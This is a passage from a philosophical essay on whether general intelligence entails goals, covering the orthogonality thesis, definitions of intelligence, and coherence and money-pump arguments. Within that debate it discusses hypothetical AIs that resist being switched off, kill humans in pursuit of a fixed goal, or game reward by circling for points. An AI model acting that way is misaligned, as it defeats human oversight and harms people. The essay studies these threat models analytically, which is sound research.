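
Omohundro had a good reason to define AI this way, since he wanted to work out how systems with goals would behave. His conclusion that *intelligent systems* will tend to protect themselves and gather resources becomes misleading when people repeat it without mentioning that he had limited the term to systems with goals.

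*General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents* (Kugele and Franklin, 2020) argues instead that generally intelligent systems will probably have to be autonomous, meaning "capable of acting in pursuit of their own agendas", and that a complete lack of autonomy is incompatible with general intelligence. Its evidence is that humans and other animals with reduced autonomy may lose interest in activities, fail to concentrate or make involuntary movements. This is weak evidence about machines, because animals evolved with motivation at the centre of nearly everything they do, so damage to it affects nearly everything. A machine with a different design might not depend on it.

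Kugele and Franklin's standard is also lower than "their own agendas" suggests. They count systems trained by reinforcement learning as autonomous, although programmers choose the reward signal that strengthens the actions that work. They even include systems that carry out actions made habitual by training and never judge how good a situation is, which they describe as having an implicit agenda. Prudkov (2025), in *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, likewise treats intelligence as a characteristic of goal-directed agents, but he also expects an AGI to construct its goals together with the means of achieving them, as he thinks humans do.

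### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the best-known definition that mentions goals: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note that Legg and Hutter distilled this from more than 70 earlier definitions. The two also expressed it as a formula:

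$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's intelligence, as a single number;
- $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a policy;
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward;
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with total reward limited to 1 in each;
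- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment;
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit of program length. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the first and nothing in the others would score 0.25. A generalist that earned 60% of the reward in all three would score $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, so it would count as more intelligent without earning the full reward in any of them.

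Some choice of weights is unavoidable. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) cites the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, which show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible task counts equally. Legg and Hutter avoid this tie by giving simple environments more weight. Their formula is a definition rather than a practical test, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment.

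The goals in the formula belong to the test. The environment hands out the reward, and no symbol stands for anything that the agent wants. $\pi$ can be any policy at all, including that of Shah's twitching robot, which would just get a low score. The paperclip maximiser might get a low score too, which is odd for a machine that people imagine as superintelligent. It doesn't value reward for its own sake, so in an environment where reward has nothing to do with paperclips it would have no reason to collect any. (It might collect some for instrumental reasons, for example if it expected people to trust a high-scoring machine with a factory.)

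Still, a high score is hard to get without something like a goal. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to find out which actions bring reward, take them, and change them when they stop working. This comes close to having a goal in the strong sense, although the goal comes from outside. You could say that a successful agent has one permanent goal, to get reward, or that it takes on a new assigned goal in each environment, but the formula gives it the same score either way.

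On its own, the oracle would collect very little reward. But a short program could repeatedly query it for the action that would bring the most reward, then carry out that action. Together they would score about as high as anything could. The goal would be in the short program, though nearly all the intelligence would be in the oracle.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell assigns the goals to the agent instead. Müller and Cannon quote his view that something is intelligent to the extent that its actions are "likely to achieve what it wants". The paperclip maximiser does very well by this standard, but so does anything that is easily satisfied. If Dennett's lectern wants only to stay where it is, it succeeds every time. A definition like Russell's therefore needs to account for how many goals a system could achieve and how hard they are, which again requires a list of goals drawn up by someone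 else. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and proposes separating agency from intelligence, even though this means moving beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

### Definitions that leave goals out

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Suppose that two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million. Chollet would count the first as more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, in his view, because a programmer can produce it with enough data or build it in. Peter Voss, whom Kugele and Franklin quote, had similarly written in 2007 that the mark of general intelligence was "being able to acquire and improve"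 knowledge and skills. Neither definition requires the learner to want anything. By Chollet's standard, the oracle's intelligence depends on how it got its answers, so it would have great skill but hardly any intelligence if its makers had stored them all in an enormous table in advance.

Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that already knew everything, or had unlimited time to calculate, would not need intelligence in this sense, so a perfect oracle might not qualify as intelligent. An oracle on real hardware would qualify if it had to work out its answers from incomplete information in limited time. The definition doesn't mention goals, but "adapt" implies that some responses are better than others, without specifying who or what sets the standard.

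Two more recent proposals resemble examinations. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), rates a system's performance from "emerging" to "superhuman" and separately considers how wide a range of tasks it covers. It rates autonomy on another scale, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that works on its own. On this account, greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it. The oracle would therefore be superhuman in performance and low in autonomy, and its low autonomy would not stop it from counting as an AGI.

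Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether a system has the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and give each a tenth of the marks. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision, hearing and several kinds of memory. None of them measures motivation. An oracle that could see, hear and remember could get full marks without ever acting on its own initiative, because the examiner starts every test. A paperclip maximiser could also get full marks if it saw some advantage in cooperating.

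A person who sits an examination is trying to pass it, and examiners rely on this, but they try to keep effort from affecting the mark. A brilliant mathematics student who hands in a blank page gets zero, but nobody concludes that the student has lost their ability.

Majumdar's definition shows how goals can return under another name. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability $\mu$ of meeting each task $\tau$, a measure of performance $\Pi$ and a budget $B$ of time, memory and other resources. (His $\mu$ is different from Legg and Hutter's.) An agent $A$ has to satisfy nine conditions. One of them, breadth, is

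$$P_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\geq\theta\big)\geq 1-\delta$$

With $\theta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.05$, for example, the agent must score at least 0.7 on a randomly chosen task at least 95% of the time. Majumdar also requires autonomy, meaning that the agent can carry out a high-level goal somebody gives it without special reprogramming. Kugele and Franklin use the same word to mean having an agenda of one's own. People who agree that an AGI must be autonomous may therefore disagree about whether it needs goals of its own.

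Under Majumdar's approach, "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete statement until somebody specifies the tasks. He proves that if an agent fails at any task, a change in how often each task comes up can stop it from counting as an AGI. He overstates this result by describing the necessary change as arbitrarily small. His proof moves more than $\delta$ of the probability onto the failed task, which in the example above means a shift of more than five percentage points. Even so, whether the oracle counts as an AGI depends on the tasks. It passes if they are all questions, but if one is to run a company for a year, it fails unless people or other software act on its advice.

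### Requiring an intelligent being to question its goals

None of these definitions excludes the paperclip maximiser outright, though some people think a good definition should. In the forum post *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, the poster imagines putting each algorithm that could run on finite hardware into a robot body in a simulation of the Earth, then selecting the one with the highest expected number of paperclips. This algorithm will not question its goal or reprogram itself with a different one, since either would reduce the number of paperclips it could expect to make. The poster concludes that it lacks doubt, self-reflection and any competence in ethics, and that so many gaps would make it a collection of narrow systems rather than an AGI.

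Part of this is doubtful because the contest selects whichever algorithm makes the most paperclips. Creativity, a grasp of how ideas connect and an awareness of one's own ignorance surely help with making paperclips, so the winner will tend to have them. The poster also needs to claim that no algorithm can have these abilities in full without changing its goal. That could be true, and it would be an important discovery about minds, but the poster says only that the consequences of such a restriction are unclear.

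One commenter replied that most people use "AGI" for an AI that can solve many problems in many environments, which includes some systems that can't question their final goals. The commenter also argued that even if the *most* dangerous AI would never question itself, one that does could still be dangerous. The poster answered that robots with true general intelligence would generally defeat an army of narrow ones, because war requires imagination and a view of the whole. Unlike the definition, this is a prediction about what machines can do, and it could turn out to be false.

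The oracle is hard to classify under this kind of definition. It could reason very well about whether maximising paperclips is a worthwhile goal, but if it has no goals, it can't question its own. Whether it counts as generally intelligent depends on whether the definition requires reasoning well about goals or revising one's own, and the post doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

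Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who are philosophers, develop a more careful version of the idea. They reconstruct the usual case for existential risk, meaning the risk that AI drives humanity to extinction, as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

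Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 requires *general intelligence*, an intellect like a human's but greater. Premise 2, a short form of the orthogonality thesis, requires *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes, so they test the argument using each meaning in both premises.

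Humans can reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to see that there were better things to do. An intellect far beyond human level should be able to do the same, so premise 2 looks false if it refers to general intelligence.

A chess program has a great deal of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider a wider situation than the game and realise that people might switch it off, which would stop it from winning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They count this ability to move between narrower and wider views as a mark of general intelligence. They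 ask why a machine with enough of it to be dangerous would stop short of considering whether its goal is a good one.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the question with a hugely improved Go program. In the usual story, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and also that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet apparently it can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the third.

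### A machine that reflects and carries on

The mathematician Olle Häggström denies that the meaning of intelligence has to change. He argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't find any part of it that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change the goal as a result.

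Suppose the paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and because it still has its old goal, it judges them by the number of paperclips each would produce. Keeping the old goal is nearly always better by that standard, so the machine carries on as before, even after applying all its intelligence to the question.

In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser can change its final goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that captures the maximiser and offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips for ever if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If the maximiser refuses, the machine will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find. The maximiser accepts because that way there will be more paperclips.

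Häggström replies to the Go example that "can't think" is ambiguous. The machine can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but it may be unable to conclude that it does, just as a more intelligent being is less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means Go victories, killing everybody has zero utility when it doesn't change the number of victories, and the machine is right to say so. If "utility" means something else, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine may agree that killing everybody would be terrible by that measure and not care.

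Häggström acknowledges that the weak point is his assumption that the machine's goal is stable. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular. It makes stability part of the definition of a final goal, so no change of mind could count against the theory.

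Häggström also writes that intelligence would lead to good goals only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström is sceptical, but he allows that if they were all true, most of his reasoning would fail.

Dung thinks in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even this combination might not help. Many philosophers accept *moral internalism*, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without some motivation to do it. Dung reads this as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Imagine a machine that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but not that such a machine is impossible.

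Dung's main objection to Müller and Cannon is that they confuse the ability to reason about morality with a motive to act on it. A machine could write the best ethics papers in the world and still care only about paperclips. He argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system can't have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals. Reinforcement learning suggests that it often can, since programmers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles. Dung leaves open whether this extends to the full range of difficult real-world tasks. If only some rewards can produce such broad ability, general intelligence would limit which goals a machine could have.

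Müller and Cannon raise a good question, and Häggström plausibly answers that a machine can step back from its task, examine its goal and still have no reason to give it up. His answer works for a machine that judges everything by a single fixed standard, but it doesn't show that general intelligence usually takes that form.

### Armstrong's case that such agents can exist

Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. He says the thesis is false if you take it literally, and he sets aside exceptions like those Bostrom allowed, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

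He also avoids arguing about the word "intelligence", saying that "efficiency" would suit him better because he means only the ability to achieve goals in varied situations. He adds in a footnote that he has to assume an AI has goals, and that a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if it always ends up making ice cream, then making ice cream is one of its goals. Like Bostrom, he therefore offers no argument for premise 1.

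His argument starts from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which pursues any reward it is given as well as any agent could. No real computer could run AIXI, but he imagines asking an agent like it to design a machine that could run in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. If the agent can succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the agent itself is not. Someone who denies the thesis must say that the agent would fail, and that a whole society would too, even with a million years to work on the problem and a powerful being promising great rewards for success.

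For machines with human-level intelligence, Armstrong points to how varied human goals are and how easily people take on new ones. Employees are paid to organise, build and sell things they have no interest in. An AI could contain both an employee and an employer. A capable part would work for an internal reward, and a simple part, which needs only enough intelligence to count, would give that reward only for paperclips.

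His argument about superintelligent machines uses the oracle. If the oracle were attached to a human-level AI that wants paperclips, the AI would ask it what would result from each available action and take the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks such a thing is impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle.

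This is a better reply to Müller and Cannon than the argument from AIXI. They already point out that AIXI cannot revise its reward, so they could deny that AIXI is generally intelligent. But the oracle can be as wise about ethics as they like, and could explain why paperclips are a poor thing to live for if the other half of the system asked. To block the argument, they would have to say that an oracle must refuse to answer questions from a partner with bad goals, or that it can't understand the world so well without acquiring goals of its own.

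Armstrong claims to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could actually build, not to have proved it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises him for arguing against a needlessly strong claim, that every superintelligence designed by humans must end up with one of a small set of goals. A more moderate opponent could say that intelligence makes some goals much more likely than others. Showing that a paperclip maximiser is possible would not refute this, though it would refute the claim that intelligence is incompatible with such a goal.

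### What a definition can settle

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah considers how he would respond to someone who insists that intelligence includes goals. He would keep the same proposal but describe it differently, arguing that people may not want to build superintelligent AI at all, because they could build other things that are as useful without the corresponding risks.

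The same reply works against people who define intelligence so that a paperclip maximiser cannot have it. A machine that can outwit everyone who tries to stop it and turn their cities into paperclips is just as dangerous if we decide it isn't truly intelligent. Müller and Cannon nearly grant this. They conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and object only to blaming superintelligence for that damage.

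Definitions matter in an argument because a word has to keep the same meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon were right to check this, whatever one thinks of their result, and the argument about aligned paperclip machines needs the same check. Adopting Omohundro's definition would make it true that anything generally intelligent has goals (premise 1). But "AGI" would then mean a system with goals in the conclusion too, so the argument would no longer cover an oracle that has no goals but gets full marks on Hendrycks's tests. If general intelligence requires giving up foolish goals, the paperclip machine is not an AGI, and it is a mistake to call it one in the conclusion. It might still count as aligned, since premise 2 doesn't mention intelligence.

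It is better, then, to leave goals out of the definition of general intelligence and make people demonstrate any connection between the two. On that definition, Kugele and Franklin's claim about autonomy is a hypothesis that a working oracle with no agenda would refute.

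## Whether consistent choice requires goals

Decision theory supplies the best-known reason to think that general intelligence brings goals with it, even for someone who leaves goals out of the definition. The reasoning is attractive because it seems to assume almost nothing about how the machine works:

- If an agent has inconsistent preferences, somebody can exploit it by offering it a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off by its own standards.
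- Nobody will be able to exploit a highly intelligent agent in this way.
- An agent that nobody can exploit maximises expected utility.
- An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals.

People call this a *coherence argument* because it starts from the requirement that an agent's preferences be consistent. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Adam Bales, 2023) traces arguments of this form to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. If all four claims are true, premise 1 is also true, at least for highly intelligent agents.

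### Expected utility

Bales starts with a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is $0.5\times10+0.5\times(-4)=3$ pounds. Expected utility theory uses the same calculation, but replaces money with *utility*, a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome, and uses the agent's own degrees of belief as the probabilities. The expected utility of an act $a$ is

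$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where $Cr(s)$ is how likely the agent thinks it is that the world is in state $s$, and $U(s_a)$ is the utility of what happens if it does $a$ in that state. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance of rain. Getting wet has a utility of 0 for you, staying dry with your hands free has a utility of 10, and carrying an umbrella has a utility of 7 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of $0.2\times10+0.8\times0=2$, so you should take it.

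An agent can maximise expected utility without ever doing this sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms are about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with various probabilities:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
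- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases. (The same goes for any other percentage.)
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if A were likely enough, and would keep B if C were likely enough.

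Nothing in the theorem concerns exploitation. People make that connection with a different kind of argument, the money pump.

### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 dollars.

| Trade | Holds afterwards | Dollars left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
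| B for A | A | 7 |

The agent wanted to make each of these trades, yet it is back where it started and 3 dollars poorer. If the offers continue, it will repeat the trades until its money runs out. No utility function fits its preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

The agent can lose money even if nobody is trying to cheat it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste a lot of money on taxis between the three cities.

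There is a good case against circular preferences, but maximising expected utility requires all four axioms, and avoiding such preferences is only part of one of them.

### Agents that cannot compare everything

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that no one has proved an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. He says that some of the theorems cited for this claim, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are not about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern choosing worse options over better ones, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

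*Dutch book* arguments concern exploitation, but they only constrain what an agent believes. Suppose an oracle gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. Someone who trusts it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to collect $1. The oracle therefore needs consistent probabilities to be much use, but it could have them without caring whether it rains.

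Thornley mainly argues against completeness. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one pot will make you prefer it. But you might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. A utility function can't represent it, because the album would need the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, which would make the extra dollar worthless.

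An agent with gaps looks easy to exploit. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows it can swap A for B and then B for A−. It has no objection to either swap, but if it makes both, it loses a dollar for nothing.

It can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it swaps A for B, it has turned down A, so it must refuse A− and keep B. It therefore ends up with A or B, and it preferred none of the available options to either. Refusing A− goes against none of its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

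Thornley proves that this works generally, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades it will be offered. Suppose it gives up A for a later choice between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires it to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would never have given up A. An agent can therefore be safe from every money pump against incomplete preferences and still not maximise expected utility.

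Shah replied in the comments with a short theorem that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it doesn't prove that such an agent maximises expected utility. By the end they agreed about the mathematics, and disagreed only about whether other people had been making a serious mistake or just leaving assumptions unstated, as people often do when they describe a theorem in English.

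John Wentworth and David Lorell think that incomplete preferences won't last, because a system that has them has an incentive to complete them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) they imagine sharing a pizza and accepting a new topping only if both of them prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth likes anchovy less than either, and Lorell likes it more than either. When they have mushroom, Wentworth vetoes anchovy, and when they have anchovy, Lorell vetoes pepperoni. Before the offers start, they could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which they both prefer.

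They admit that it is odd for their pizza eaters to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, considers agents that choose between whole plans, using a rule similar to Thornley's but stricter. He proves that these agents never accept a sure loss, even when they are uncertain what will happen, and that they can avoid one without completing their preferences. His example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. Petersen's proofs suggest that the pizza eaters lose out because they judge each trade separately, and that planning ahead would have been enough to prevent this.

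### Continuity and Savage's axioms

Bales suspects that some money pump for completeness is good enough for predicting behaviour. He thinks money pump arguments fail most clearly for continuity. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never risk C for a chance of A, however small the risk. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk or even a 0.01% risk. Each penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales adds that a sensible AGI might behave like this if, for example, it thought the suffering of infinitely many people was infinitely bad.

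The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Shuo Li (2026), in *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, presents a proof, found with Jingni Yang, that an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between an option and a strictly better one.

For example, suppose a machine picks a positive whole number, and each number has probability zero although the machine is certain to pick one. Savage's framework allows this because it doesn't require the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases to add up to the probability of the whole. One option is worth nothing whatever happens. The other is worth $1/n$ units of utility if the machine picks $n$, so it is better in every case. But the probability that $n$ is a million or less is zero, so the expected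 gain is at most a millionth of a unit. The same reasoning works for every larger number, so the expected gain is zero. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two options.

*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists several ways to block such results, including the usual requirement that probabilities add up across infinitely many cases, or an extra axiom that an agent must prefer the better option. The result probably makes little difference to real machines, which can distinguish only finitely many cases, and Li calls its implications for alignment speculative. But it weakens the argument for coherence that maximising expected utility guarantees an agent won't settle for a worse option.

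### Whether an AGI would avoid exploitation

Even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable, an AGI might violate them anyway. Those who think it wouldn't usually argue that its makers will work hard to make it competent, and that competitors will displace systems that waste resources. Bales accepts that this creates some pressure to satisfy the axioms, but doubts that removing every exploitable preference would be worthwhile.

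A weakness does an agent no harm if no one exploits it. To exploit an AGI's circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone would have to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have some of the mineral. Consistent preferences also don't protect against most of the ways people actually take advantage of each other. Fraudsters use false information, and investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than the people they trade with. Both methods work on someone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms.

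Checking an AGI's preferences for consistency across every detailed way the world could be would take an impossible amount of computation, and the effort might be better spent on teaching the AGI about the stock market. An AGI with circular preferences also might not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will give up resources to get A when its maker would rather have had C.

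A company can succeed even if its board has circular preferences. Suppose that a board has three members, and that Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because circular preferences seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

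Wentworth and Lorell would object that Bales's emphasis on exploiters is misplaced, because everyone faces choices all the time. The example of the person wasting money on taxis supports their objection. But ordinary life will expose only some of an agent's inconsistencies, so this is a reason to expect an AGI to be consistent in situations it often meets, not in all possible ones. Bales reaches much the same view.

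### From maximising utility to pursuing goals

Even if an AGI maximises expected utility, whether it pursues goals in the strong sense depends on what its utility function is about. Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, and he concludes in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour is compatible with maximising *some* utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is useful to an agent that already has preferences between outcomes, but it gives no reason why an intelligent system should have any.

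Even the victim of a money pump can count as a maximiser. Bales describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent may prefer a banana after the first trade, a carrot after the second and an apple after the third, in which case it got what it wanted. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They have spent money to end up where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

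These examples raise a problem for the coherence argument. If an agent may care about anything, including the order in which things happen, then maximising expected utility rules out no behaviour. The axioms rule some behaviour out only if we restrict what the agent may care about, for example to which fruit it ends up with. But that restriction assumes the agent cares about a certain kind of outcome, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

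In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the agent values only its final state. Suppose that it could move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, Y can't be better than X, because the agent stays in X when it could move to Y. X can't be better than Y either, because the agent also stays in Y if it starts there. The same is true of every pair of states, so the behaviour is optimal only if the agent values all final states equally. The theorem involves no trades or swindlers, and it shows that behaviour can be inconsistent with pursuing *any* distant outcome. But it doesn't show that an intelligent agent must pursue one.

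Nobody would build the twitching robot, but useful systems can also have utility functions that concern their own actions. Imagine a program that works out which share trade would earn the most, makes that trade if it is legal, and otherwise does nothing. It maximises a function that gives 1 for following this policy and 0 for departing from it. It arguably has a goal in the strong sense, since it looks for profit and changes its trades when prices change, but it has no reason to seize control of the stock exchange. It might be harder to train than a program that simply pursues profit, because developers can see profits every day, but a court can take years to decide whether a trade was legal. We can't infer from the axioms whether developers will accept this extra difficulty.

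Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses a connection. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if the most *efficient* way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. Like Dennett's test, this criterion counts a chess program as having a goal and excludes the twitching robot. The robot is excluded because a short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" would predict it just as well as a longer one that models the whole world.

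Shah replied that this can't support an argument about danger, because it also applies to harmless systems. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez partly answers this objection by also suggesting a comparison of the lengths of the shortest programs that predict the system, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers. That makes his proposal a good test for goals. He also expects most systems more intelligent than their observers to pass it, but he left his reasons for another post, and the coherence argument was meant to provide those reasons.

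### A pressure towards goals

Grace's main objection is that Shah considers only what is logically possible. Consistency might make goal-directed behaviour more *likely* without making other behaviour impossible. She also points out that systems can behave identically for different reasons. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one because they are happy there and the other because they are arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once the argument is over.

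Her example of an AI with such a conflict is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades it to 7 dollars to add morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for less than the original 5 dollars would have bought. If the assistant didn't want exactly this sequence of purchases, but prefers better memberships and saving money and weighs them differently each time it compares two offers, it is wasting money by its own standards. That gives both the assistant and its makers a reason to change it, and more consistent assistants may drive it out of the market.

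Grace thinks such changes would usually make a system more goal-directed. If it values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to choose red and blue balls in some elaborate sequence. It will then want roughly what it wanted before and waste less pursuing it. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure to become consistent is, and that humans remain inconsistent despite it.

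Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target, which was the inference from being intelligent to caring about anything. He thinks her argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but then it has assumed some goal-directedness from the start. Grace agreed that the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals at all. They settled on dividing the argument into two steps. In the first, an intelligent system gets some drive towards something, at least some of the time. In the second, a system with that drive comes to pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence may help to explain the second step, but it doesn't explain the first, which Shah considers the weaker.

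Ngo's more basic worry is that nobody can say what it means for a real agent, as opposed to one in a formal model, to maximise expected utility. He compares utility to the health points of video game characters. One could prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with real health, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make no progress. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a health-point theory that worked for real patients would greatly help in deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that designing an AGI was more like designing a liver. His worry affects Grace's argument because her argument relies on preferences inside the system that are distinct from its behaviour, and she concedes that it isn't clear what should count as such a preference.

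A modest version of the coherence argument still holds. Suppose that a system already prefers some outcomes in the world to others, that conflicts among its preferences leave it worse off in situations it actually meets, and that it or its makers can notice and correct them. It will then probably pursue those outcomes more consistently over time. So there is some reason to expect that an AI with an erratic liking for paperclips, among other things, would become better at getting them. But the argument gives no reason to expect an oracle without preferences to develop any, so it doesn't show that every generally intelligent system has goals.

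## Whether solving hard problems requires goals

Coherence arguments don't show that an oracle has goals if it has no preferences to make consistent. But perhaps nobody could build a good oracle without giving it goals, because answering hard questions might involve pursuing goals. This argument from competence, which starts with planning, is a better case for premise 1.

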